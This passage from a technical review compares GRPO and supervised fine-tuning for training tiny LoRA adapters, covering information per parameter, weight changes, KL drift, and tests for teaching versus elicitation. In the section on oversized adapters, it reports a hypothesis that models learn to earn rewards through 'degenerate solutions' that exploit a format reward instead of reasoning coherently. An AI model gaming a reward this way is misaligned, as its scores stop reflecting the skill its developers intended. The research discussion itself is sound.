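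Tan and colleagues then compared how much information SFT and GRPO store when they train the same adapter on the same task. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 2,000 three-digit additions. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To separate memorising from learning to add, they measured how much better each adapter encoded the answers it had trained on than the answers to new sums. They then subtracted the same difference measured with adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, SFT stored about 193 bits about its training examples and GRPO about 57. This threefold difference is rough because the results varied by tens of bits between runs.

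GRPO stored some information here because the model already got most sums right. Each time the model sampled a correct answer, training made that whole answer more likely, so the weights gradually recorded it. The one-bit limit applies to what training can learn from the checker, but the weights can still record text that the model often produces.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this limit in a second task by hiding secrets in the training data that the model could not work out from the question, such as a two-digit code for an invented user. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none of the information in either. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers during the run, of which at most ten were correct. It never sampled a correct eight-digit code. Both tasks are artificial and the model is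 small, but the experiment confirms that the two methods can store very different amounts of information at equal accuracy.

### Separating the useful part from the noise

A reinforcement learning run generates far more text than an SFT dataset contains. Morris and colleagues argue that most of this text is noise, and that the only useful information is the reward, which carries at most one bit for each of the $k$ answers to a question. They also argue that repeated sampling separates this information from the noise.

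Suppose some of a model's answers include intermediate steps and some open with a polite phrase. Writing out the steps helps the model answer correctly, so steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Over many samples, the reinforcement learning updates that favour them add up. The polite phrase is equally common in correct and wrong answers, so the updates for and against it cancel out. In SFT, the model sees one finished solution with no indication of which features made it correct. If every solution opens with the phrase, the model learns the phrase along with the steps. A large adapter has room for both, but a very small one may use its few parameters to learn the phrase instead of the steps.

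Morris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their comparison of the two methods is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. SFT may have done badly because the solutions they used for it were worse than the model's own, which has nothing to do with storage. The addition experiment by Tan and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because its answers were only a few digits long and contained hardly any irrelevant detail.

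Morris and colleagues say that reinforcement learning provides less information to training than SFT does, but also that it makes "more information-dense updates". "Information-dense" here describes what the trained parameters achieve. A 26-byte update from reinforcement learning improves accuracy more than a 26-byte update from SFT, so each stored bit is more useful. This does not mean that reinforcement learning stores more bits in each parameter, and in the experiments by Tan and colleagues it stored fewer.

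### Would a richer reward need a larger adapter?

If the amount of information in the reward determines how large an adapter has to be, a reward that carries more information should require a higher rank. In a 2026 course project at Stanford, Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tested this prediction on the pretrained-only Qwen3-1.7B. The project trained the model on MATH with GRPO and three kinds of reward:

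- one reward for the whole answer, depending on whether the result was correct
- one reward for each line of reasoning, from a second model that judged how plausible the line was
- one reward for each token, depending on how probable a larger model, Qwen3-8B, found it

Gernitis ran each kind at five ranks from 1 to 256 and with full fine-tuning, three times each. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

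| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Per line (best score during training) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 performed about as well as full fine-tuning for all three rewards, and higher ranks brought no consistent benefit. At every rank, the reward per line led the model to write longer and longer answers, because more lines could earn more reward. Eventually it ran out of space before giving a result, and accuracy fell to about zero.

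Gernitis concludes that the prediction is false and that the stability of training matters more than the amount of information, but the experiment was too small to support such strong conclusions. Each run had 100 steps with 16 answers per step, so the reward per answer supplied at most 1,600 bits in total. Even the reward per token may not have come close to filling a rank-1 adapter, since a larger model's judgements on thousands of similar tokens are bound to repeat much of the same information. The test set was also small, with only 100 problems. The project shows that a reward can be much denser without immediately requiring a higher rank, but testing the prediction properly would require training for long enough that the information supplied exceeds the adapter's capacity.

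### Why should 208 bits be enough?

The bit count explains why the rank-1 adapter was large enough, since it could store more information than the rewards supplied, but it explains much less about why 13 parameters were enough. In the GSM8K experiment, the model gave four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13 parameters have 16 bits each, or 208 in total. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter would need up to 45,000 parameters to store everything in the rewards, which is thousands of times more than the 13 that worked.

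The amount of information worth keeping from training may be far below the upper limit on what training receives, because thousands of verdicts may all favour the same change. For example, if a model does better whenever it writes out its steps, every question on which this matters provides evidence for the same lesson, which only has to be stored once. The number of bits this takes depends on what the model can already do. If it already has a thousand ways of answering and one works best, ten bits are enough to pick that one out. Describing a new method to a model that lacks it would take far more.

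Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and that training only has to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. They did not test this theory.

Tan and colleagues attached the same adapters to a model with random weights. At first a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random model's outputs were too weak to make any token likely. After they added one trainable number to scale those outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on the pretrained model. Pretraining therefore does not increase how much an adapter can store. A few bits have a large effect in a pretrained model because of the computations they can trigger in its frozen weights.

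### How many weights does full fine-tuning change?

The second explanation is that training a model on its own answers changes the model only slightly. The first support for this came from comparisons of weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Although full fine-tuning could have changed every weight, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

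Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed in the original run. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses the model's own answers, the retrained model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original run. All of its weights ended up within 0.0001 of their values in the original run. Finding out which weights to train takes a complete training run, so this is not a way to build a small adapter. The subset is also large, since a fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion parameters.

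The kind of text used for training seemed to have the most effect on how many weights changed. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-tuning method applied to unfamiliar answers left only about 7%. The penalty for drifting from the reference model made almost no difference. With the usual restraints, including this penalty, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without them.

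Much of this apparent lack of change came from rounding. Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight of 0.02 by less than half that, the stored value stays the same. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format. The resulting models performed identically, but nearly all their weights changed.

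In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to bfloat16, because the fixed tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used can miss real changes in very small weights. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. This difference largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, because larger updates cross the rounding threshold. It is therefore more accurate to say that reinforcement learning changes most weights very little than that it leaves them unchanged.

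Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only partly explains which weights change. They compared five published models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In a typical layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had found similar overlaps. Zhu and colleagues also rearranged the numbers in two layers' weights without changing the model's behaviour, and the overlap in those layers dropped to chance. Rounding hides small changes, but the pretrained weights influence where the larger ones occur.

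### A sparse update is not a low-rank update

The small updates in these findings are sparse, meaning they change few weights. This is very different from having low rank, as LoRA's updates do. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, changing only the diagonal entries affects 0.02% of the weights, yet this update has the highest possible rank, because each changed entry acts on a different input and a different output. Adding 0.001 to every entry changes all 16.8 million weights, but that update has rank 1.

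Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning produces updates that are sparse but high-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their average rank was over 99% of the maximum, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every training method they tried, including SFT. So the sparsity of full updates does not explain why LoRA works. Their high rank does not show that LoRA should fail either, because rank counts a very weak component as much as a strong one. Many different updates can also lead to the same accuracy, and full fine-tuning is not designed to find the one with the lowest rank.

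Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for both cases. According to their analysis, reinforcement learning mostly avoids the strongest directions in each weight matrix, where a small change would disturb the model a lot, and makes modest changes elsewhere, which a low-rank adapter can approximate. In support, they found that PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the strongest directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. Learning was also slowest when they trained only the half of the weights most closely tied to the strong directions.

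This account doesn't easily explain TinyLoRA, which can use only the strongest directions of each matrix and works best with just the top two. Full fine-tuning may avoid the strong directions when its updates are unrestricted, and avoiding them may make larger adapters more stable, but reinforcement learning can succeed without doing so. Zhu and colleagues did not test adapters with only a few parameters, which may be too constrained to cause the damage they saw with PiSSA.

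### Staying close to the base model's answers

Changes in a model's weights are a poor guide to changes in its behaviour. It is better to compare the probabilities of its answers before and after training, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One version takes answers from the trained model and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable training made each one.

Suppose the base model gives a short correct solution with probability 0.3, a long correct solution with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest model that is always correct keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model. In this example, it gives the short solution with probability 0.75 and the long one with probability 0.25, and its distance from the base model is $\log_2(1/0.4)$, or 1.3 bits. SFT on a dataset that contains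 only the long solution trains the model towards always giving that solution, which is a distance of 3.3 bits. If the base model gave the dataset's solution with a probability of one in a million, the distance would be about 20 bits.

Sampling answers and keeping the correct ones produces exactly these closest proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient ends at the model closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. The proof assumes that mixing any two models the training could reach gives another model it could reach. This is not true of neural networks, so experiments have to show whether the result applies to real training.

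Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, trying many settings for both GRPO and SFT. They omitted the penalty for drifting from the base model. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, SFT had lowered the model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks much more than GRPO had. The KL divergence on the new task, this time averaged over the base model's answers, accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot. In a small image-recognition task where training could run to completion, it accounted for 96%, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%.

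Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find out whether this advantage comes from using the model's own answers or from making wrong answers less likely. One method trained only on the model's own correct answers, and it stayed about as close to the base model as GRPO. Another used correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, and it drifted about as far as SFT. In the image task, they also calculated the correct labels closest to the base model's predictions and used them for SFT. That model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from training on text close to what the model already produces, and SFT can have the same advantage with such text.

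This suggests training small adapters with SFT on the model's own correct answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently with such data, but their comparison used only the dataset's solutions. Good results with 13 parameters would show that the training text matters more than the algorithm. They would not distinguish between the two explanations, because selecting the correct answers also uses one verdict from the checker per sample.

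Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, using OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with public training data. They trained it on school mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The SFT model's KL divergence from the base model rose early and steeply, while the GRPO model's rose slowly and levelled off much lower. SFT also changed the weights more. In both runs the largest changes were in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens affect the current one.

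GRPO's gains were small, however. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 35% to 40%, compared with 42% after three passes of SFT, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. GRPO also lowered the score on a test of following instructions from 68% to 47%, though one pass of SFT lowered it to 22%. The learning rate for SFT was about fifty times higher, which by itself would change a model more and faster. Rajani and colleagues tried higher rates for GRPO, but training became unstable. They also tried to preserve the model's knowledge by freezing some of its layers, with mixed results. They call their findings preliminary, and the experiment does not fully support the title's claim that GRPO "amplifies existing capabilities", because it did not test what the base model could do with repeated attempts.

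Even if reinforcement learning reliably keeps a model close to its base model, a few parameters may not be enough. A model could need a slightly different correction on each of a thousand kinds of question. The total change in its answers would be small, but storing the corrections would take many parameters. By contrast, a single parameter that scales all of a model's outputs works like the temperature setting and can change the probability of every token it writes. Training thirteen parameters can succeed only if roughly the same change helps on most questions.

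## When do very small updates fall short?

Training a handful of parameters works best on larger models, on Qwen models, and on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. Outside these conditions, the update has to be larger or it achieves little. But some reported failures of small adapters may have a simpler cause, such as adapting the wrong layers or using an unsuitable learning rate.

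### Smaller models need larger updates

Morris and colleagues ran their MATH experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as well as on the 7-billion-parameter version. The two models have different numbers of matrices, so the update sizes in the table differ slightly.

| 3B model: trained parameters | Gain recovered | 7B model: trained parameters | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | 13 | 66% |
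| 63 | 47% | 49 | 62% |
| 252 | 80% | 196 | 87% |
| 504 | 88% | 392 | 95% |
| 129,024 | 93% | 100,352 | 96% |

The smaller model needed somewhere between 63 and 252 trained parameters to recover the share that the larger one recovered with 13. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, both in absolute number and as a share of the model.

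The uncertainty about starting scores affects these results too, because the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores for the 3B model also come from Zeng and colleagues. The 95% threshold also favours larger models, which start closer to their best performance. In the main TinyLoRA table, the 7B model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.7% after full fine-tuning, so by those figures it passes the threshold without any training. Morris and colleagues suggest that many tasks may require training only a handful of parameters in models with trillions of them, but they did not test models that large.

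Supervised training can depend even more sharply on model size. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), SFT on only 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. Training a rank-1 adapter with around 10 million parameters, about 0.03% of the 32B model's total, also substantially improved that model. The 1.5B model has far more parameters than the adapter, so a lack of trainable parameters does not explain why the smaller models failed.

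Small adapters can still work on small models in reinforcement learning, where a rank-1 adapter was enough even for the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Gernitis's project. The results above come from a different task, in which a model imitates a few long solutions from a much larger model instead of improving on its own answers. They suggest that a large model already has more reasoning ability than a small one for a brief training run to bring out.

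### Llama needs about ten times as many parameters as Qwen

Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, while a Llama model of the same size reached 60%. In their main comparison, Llama reached 85% with 500 trained parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. This fits Kulkarni and colleagues' finding that Llama responded weakly.

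The gap between Qwen and Llama concerns updates of a few to several hundred parameters, since a rank-1 adapter was large enough for Llama in the Thinking Machines experiments. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pretraining may explain why Qwen needs so few trained parameters. For example, Qwen may have seen similar problems, or even the test questions, during pretraining.

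On very hard problems, the choice of adapter may hardly matter. Kazakov and Javat trained several kinds of adapter on the hardest DeepMath problems, using three models of about 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The best score was 84.0% for Qwen3-8B, but only 3.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5% for Apertus 8B. Qwen3's developers reported pretraining it on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for each of the other two.

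Kazakov and Javat propose that the amount of pretraining affects which kind of adapter works best, though they acknowledge that the models also differ in other ways. Another, simpler explanation for the low scores is that a model that almost never answers correctly has little to learn from, whatever the adapter. They tried full fine-tuning only on Qwen, so the low scores don't show that the adapters were too small.

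### The right layers and the right learning rate

Hu and colleagues recommended adding LoRA only to the attention layers, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA works poorly. In supervised training on Llama-3.1-8B, they compared a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers with a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers. Each had about a quarter of a billion parameters, but the feed-forward adapter learned better. Adapting the attention layers as well brought no further improvement. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH.

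Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation. When a training step makes one token more likely, it also changes the probabilities of other tokens. The size of this effect depends on how closely the gradients for the two tokens align, summed over all the trained weights. The feed-forward layers contribute most to this sum because they have the most weights in these models. An adapter that covers them therefore starts to learn much as full fine-tuning does, while an attention-only adapter leaves out the largest contribution.

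An unsuitable learning rate can also make an adapter look too small. In supervised training of 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Preliminary evidence suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs of fewer than about 100 steps. The ratio is higher in short runs because LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ have almost no effect until $B$ has grown. Thinking Machines has no adequate theory for the ratio of ten.

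Batch size, the number of examples or answers behind each update, also matters. In supervised training on 10,000 examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Thinking Machines suspects the cause is that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. The problem is easy to avoid because both methods worked best with small batches.

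It is less clear whether this penalty exists in reinforcement learning. When Kazakov and Javat increased the batch size from 64 to 256, the accuracy of a rank-8 adapter fell from 78.1% to 20.3%. But they made only one pass through the data, so the larger batch size allowed only 168 updates instead of 674, and the adapter was still improving when training ended. They did not run full fine-tuning with the larger batches, so we can't tell whether it would have lost less accuracy.

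### Do other kinds of adapter work better?

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared a dozen adapters on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This small model had already learned to reason through SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Three of the alternatives to LoRA work as follows:

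- DoRA separates each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction. It trains the lengths directly and changes the directions with LoRA.
- AdaLoRA shifts rank between matrices during training.
- VeRA keeps two random matrices fixed and trains only numbers that scale them, around 50,000 in this model.

Yin and colleagues report averages that are higher than the means of their six published test scores, and they do not explain why. The table gives both.

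| What was trained | Published average | Mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| All weights | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 44.2 | 38.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The rank-1 adapter and VeRA brought no real gain by either measure. Yin and colleagues conclude that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable parameters, and that very small adapters cannot learn complex reasoning. This seems to contradict the experiments in which training only 13 or 16 parameters clearly helped.

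The starting model may explain much of the difference. A pretrained-only model can gain a lot from learning to answer at length and in the right format, but this model had already learned to do both. Even full fine-tuning raised the mean score by only 2.2 points. The remaining improvements may have needed more parameters or been too small to measure reliably.

The learning rate could also explain why rank 1 and VeRA failed. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method in the main comparison. They tried other rates with ordinary LoRA, but not with the smallest adapters. Morris and colleagues tried rates up to 20 times higher for their smallest ones. The failures therefore don't establish a minimum size, but they do show that a tiny adapter can fail under settings that suit larger ones.

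PiSSA, the adapter that starts from the strongest directions, collapsed here, as it often did for Zhu and colleagues. But MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions, also failed, with a mean score of 13.3. Yin and colleagues found that MiLoRA's updates had moved to the strongest directions. They argue that its starting values were too close to zero to keep the updates in the weak ones.

DoRA's lead over LoRA is also uncertain. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the two methods differed by less than half a point. Kazakov and Javat found no clear difference between DoRA and full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B. Over three random seeds, DoRA averaged 74.4% and full fine-tuning 73.2%, but the DoRA runs ranged from 62.5% to 84.0%.

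An adapter can also have a different rank in each layer. In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, using rank 32 in every layer, and measured the size of each layer's gradients. Sawant then repeated the training with higher ranks in the layers with larger gradients and lower ranks elsewhere, keeping the total rank the same. Accuracy was 74.5% with equal ranks, 70.0% with ranks based on gradients, and 67.5% with the unequal ranks shuffled at random among the layers, barely above the untrained model's 66.0%.

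Adjusting ranks in this way can help in supervised training, where earlier research found that a few layers have most of the gradient. Under GRPO, the largest layer gradient was only 2.17 times the smallest, so no layer was clearly unimportant. The ranks also affected the gradients. After the random shuffle, the layers given higher ranks had larger gradients, so measurements from one run were a poor guide to choosing ranks for the next.

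The 4.5-point loss is only nine problems out of 200, and it comes from single runs that reached almost the same training reward. AdaLoRA, which also ends up with unequal ranks, did slightly better than ordinary LoRA in the comparison by Yin and colleagues. Sawant's experiment is a reason to start with equal ranks, but it doesn't prove that unequal ranks are harmful.

### Can an adapter be too large?

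The collapse from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128, which Kazakov and Javat reported at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, raises the opposite problem. They tested several possible explanations:

- **Chance:** with a second random seed, rank 64 again worked and rank 256 again failed.
- **Too few answers per question:** increasing the number from 8 to 16 raised accuracy at rank 256 only from 2.3% to 6.6%.
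- **Noisy updates from small batches:** larger batches made the problem worse. At rank 64, accuracy fell to 8.7% with a batch of 128 and 6.0% with a batch of 256.
- **Updates concentrated in too few directions:** a measure of how many directions an update really uses gave 13.8 at rank 64, which worked, and 9.7 at rank 128, which failed. But it gave 18.0 at rank 256, which also failed.

In their conference abstract, Kazakov and Javat proposed that large adapters let a model earn rewards through "degenerate solutions" instead of coherent reasoning. Their reward made this possible, since it gave up to 0.75 for format and 1 for a correct answer. But in the full paper, they leave the cause unresolved. With a batch size of 256, the failed runs produced almost no correct answers at any point, so "collapse" is a misleading word for models that never began to learn the task.

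A high rank probably causes problems only in combination with particular training settings. Full fine-tuning did not fail in the same experiment, even though it trains far more parameters than any of these adapters. Nor did rank 128 fail in the Thinking Machines runs, which used a tuned learning rate.

Rank can affect how far training moves a model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, using ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. They also proved an upper limit on the divergence that rises with rank, but only for a simplified one-layer network.

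Accuracy hardly depended on the rank in these runs, but this is weak evidence that high ranks are safe, because the models may have learned very little. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored between 75.6% and 77.6% on GSM8K after training without a KL penalty, and Morris and colleagues list 76.0% for the same model before training. The runs also lasted only 300 steps.

Rottman and colleagues also compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B. Without a KL penalty, the reward dropped to zero under full fine-tuning but remained stable under LoRA. They conclude that a low rank can itself limit how far a model drifts. However, they used the same training settings for both methods, and a learning rate that suits LoRA may be much too high for full fine-tuning.

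A larger adapter can also help when training time is short. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) limited each run to 24 hours on one graphics processor, enough for a few hundred steps at most. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at adapter ranks 8, 64 and 256. Rank 8 brought little improvement. Their best run, starting from the reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 28.9% to 40.0%, a gain they attribute to rank 256. At the same rank, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B got worse on MATH500 during training.

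Khan and colleagues conclude that high ranks help general models but damage those that already specialise in mathematics. The evidence is mixed. DeepScaleR had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, yet it improved the most. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B, the reported competition scores before and after training agree to within 0.1 points on all nine measures, although both models had improved on MATH500. Scores from fresh samples of a changed model would normally differ by more than that, so these scores may not reflect the training.

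Khan and colleagues, like Kazakov and Javat, used the same learning rate for every rank, but *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that the best learning rate can depend on the rank. With a fixed learning rate, a small adapter may learn too slowly to improve in a day, while a large one may become unstable or fail to start.

### Adding tiny adapters one after another

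A single TinyLoRA adapter can use only a few directions in each weight matrix, and beyond a certain point more parameters bring little improvement. Anantha, Levato and Price (2026), in *BoostLoRA*, tried to get past this limit by training 20 tiny adapters in sequence. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current model on all the training problems and collect those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new 12-parameter TinyLoRA adapter on these problems with GRPO.
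3. Add the adapter's update to the model's weights and discard the adapter.
4. Move on to the next two directions of each weight matrix for the following round.

Because every round uses different directions, the ranks add up. Twenty updates of rank 2 produce a combined update of rank 40, although training adjusts at most 12 parameters at once and only 240 in total. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

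| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, 252 parameters | 85.4% | 66.4% |
| TinyLoRA, 8,064 parameters | 87.2% | 67.8% |
| One 12-parameter adapter with rank 40 | 85.2% | 64.8% |
| 20 adapters using the same directions | 87.7% | 67.3% |
| 20 adapters using new directions each time | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 87.0% | 69.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two sets of 20 adapters, which had the same number of rounds and parameters. The set that used new directions each time scored 1.4 points higher on GSM8K and 1.5 points higher on MATH500 than the set that reused its directions. Both performed equally well for the first eight rounds, and then the set that reused its directions stopped improving. This suggests that the available directions can limit a tiny adapter even when more training would help.

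The comparison with ordinary TinyLoRA and full fine-tuning is less reliable, because Anantha and colleagues took those mathematics scores from Morris and colleagues instead of running the training themselves. Anantha and colleagues' method also used far more computation. It took 184 hours on eight graphics processors for GSM8K, and a single adapter might have improved further with that much training.

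The size of the total gain is also doubtful. Anantha and colleagues report that the untrained model scored 76.0% on the GSM8K test, but in their own first check it solved 90.8% of the training problems. A gap of almost 15 points before any training is hard to explain unless the two scores were measured differently or the model had already seen many of the training problems. If the true starting score on the test was well above 76%, the 20 adapters added much less than 13 points.

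### Code, agents, long runs and large models

Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics. Anantha and colleagues ran one of the few tests of such small updates on programming. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They tested it on other MBPP problems and on HumanEval, the programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex.

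| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.8% | 72.6% |
| TinyLoRA, 16 parameters | 50.6% | 63.4% |
| TinyLoRA, 129,024 parameters | 54.4% | 67.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.4% | 57.9% |
| 20 adapters in sequence | 57.2% | 80.4% |

With 16 parameters, the model barely improved on the kind of problem it had trained on and lost 9 points on HumanEval, so a tiny update can make a model considerably worse at tasks outside its training data. The 20 adapters did much better on both tests, but their HumanEval score peaked at 80.4% during training and later settled at around 79%. The experiment used one small model and very little training data, so it is weak evidence about larger programming tasks.

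Agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions and responds to their results, are a larger gap in the evidence. No published experiment seems to have tried updates of tens or hundreds of parameters on them. Yin and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks and longer training to future work even for ordinary adapters. Long runs are a particularly important test because the rewards keep supplying information while the adapter's capacity stays fixed. Thinking Machines' claim that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

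Large models are also mostly untested. Thinking Machines, like Kazakov and Javat, compared adapters with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning only on models of about 8 billion parameters. Kazakov and Javat say the ranks at which training fails may differ in much larger models and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

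## How can teaching be told apart from elicitation?

Researchers use several tests to decide whether training gave a model an ability or brought out one it already had. Depending on the test, the ability counts as already present if, for example, the, original model shows it within a few sampled answers, an easily written prompt brings it out, or the training update takes little storage. These tests can give different results for the same training run, so the claim that reinforcement learning "only elicits" means little unless it specifies the test used.

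| Test | The ability was already there if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | the base model gives a correct answer within a set number of attempts | With enough attempts, guessing also succeeds |
| Prompting | some reasonable prompt makes the model do the task | Nobody can try every prompt |
| Examples | training on a few examples is enough | One long example can hold a lot of information |
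| Parameters | training a few parameters is enough | A few parameters might combine old skills in a new way |
| Information | the model absorbs few bits from the training data | The count depends on the training settings |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition for the prompting test. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to answer like a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

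Under this definition, it is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A single successful prompt is enough to prove that the ability is there, but even after a hundred prompts fail, an untried one might still work. The other tests have the same problem to varying degrees.

### What can 26 bytes hold?

Morris and colleagues trained only 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which allow at most $2^{208}$ settings, about $4 \times 10^{62}$. TinyLoRA fixes the effect of each setting before training starts, so training can only select one of the models these settings define.

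A 208-bit update can't teach a model many unrelated facts. Suppose a dataset gives each of 1,000 invented people a random code between 0 and 1,023. Each code contains ten bits, so the full list contains 10,000 bits. The update has room to spell out only 20 codes exactly. The best of the $2^{208}$ possible models might do somewhat better by luck, since it doesn't matter which codes it gets right, but it would almost certainly know no more than about 50. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter in *Physics of Language Models*. At that rate, the full list would need about 5,000 parameters.

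A new procedure can take few bits to specify. Suppose a model can already perform 1,000 different operations, and a task requires ten of them in a particular order. There are $1{,}000^{10}$ possible sequences, so specifying the right one takes about 100 bits, which is less than half of what the 13 parameters can hold. If the base model had never used that sequence, most people would say training had taught it something.

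The sampling test makes the list of codes look like elicitation and the ten-step procedure look like teaching, which is the opposite of the parameter test's result. A base model that guesses codes at random gets each one right about once in 1,024 attempts, so a sampling test with several thousand attempts would count nearly all the codes as known. The same test would almost never find the procedure, because a model choosing operations at random would need about $10^{30}$ attempts.

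A small update is therefore good evidence against one kind of teaching, the storage of many unrelated facts, but not against the assembly of a new method from existing parts. The counting argument doesn't show that such assembly happens either, because the right procedure could fit in 208 bits and still be impossible to produce by changing these particular parameters. A large update is even less informative, since full fine-tuning can change billions of weights without adding any ability.

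### Prompts, examples and adapters on one scale

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to compare three of these tests. The hypothesis in their title holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. They treat each way of adapting a model as a computer program and measure its length in bits. The program can use the model and standard software libraries for free, but it must contain everything else, such as a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

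$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Prompts and examples can take up very little space, because the program compresses them using the model's own predictions.

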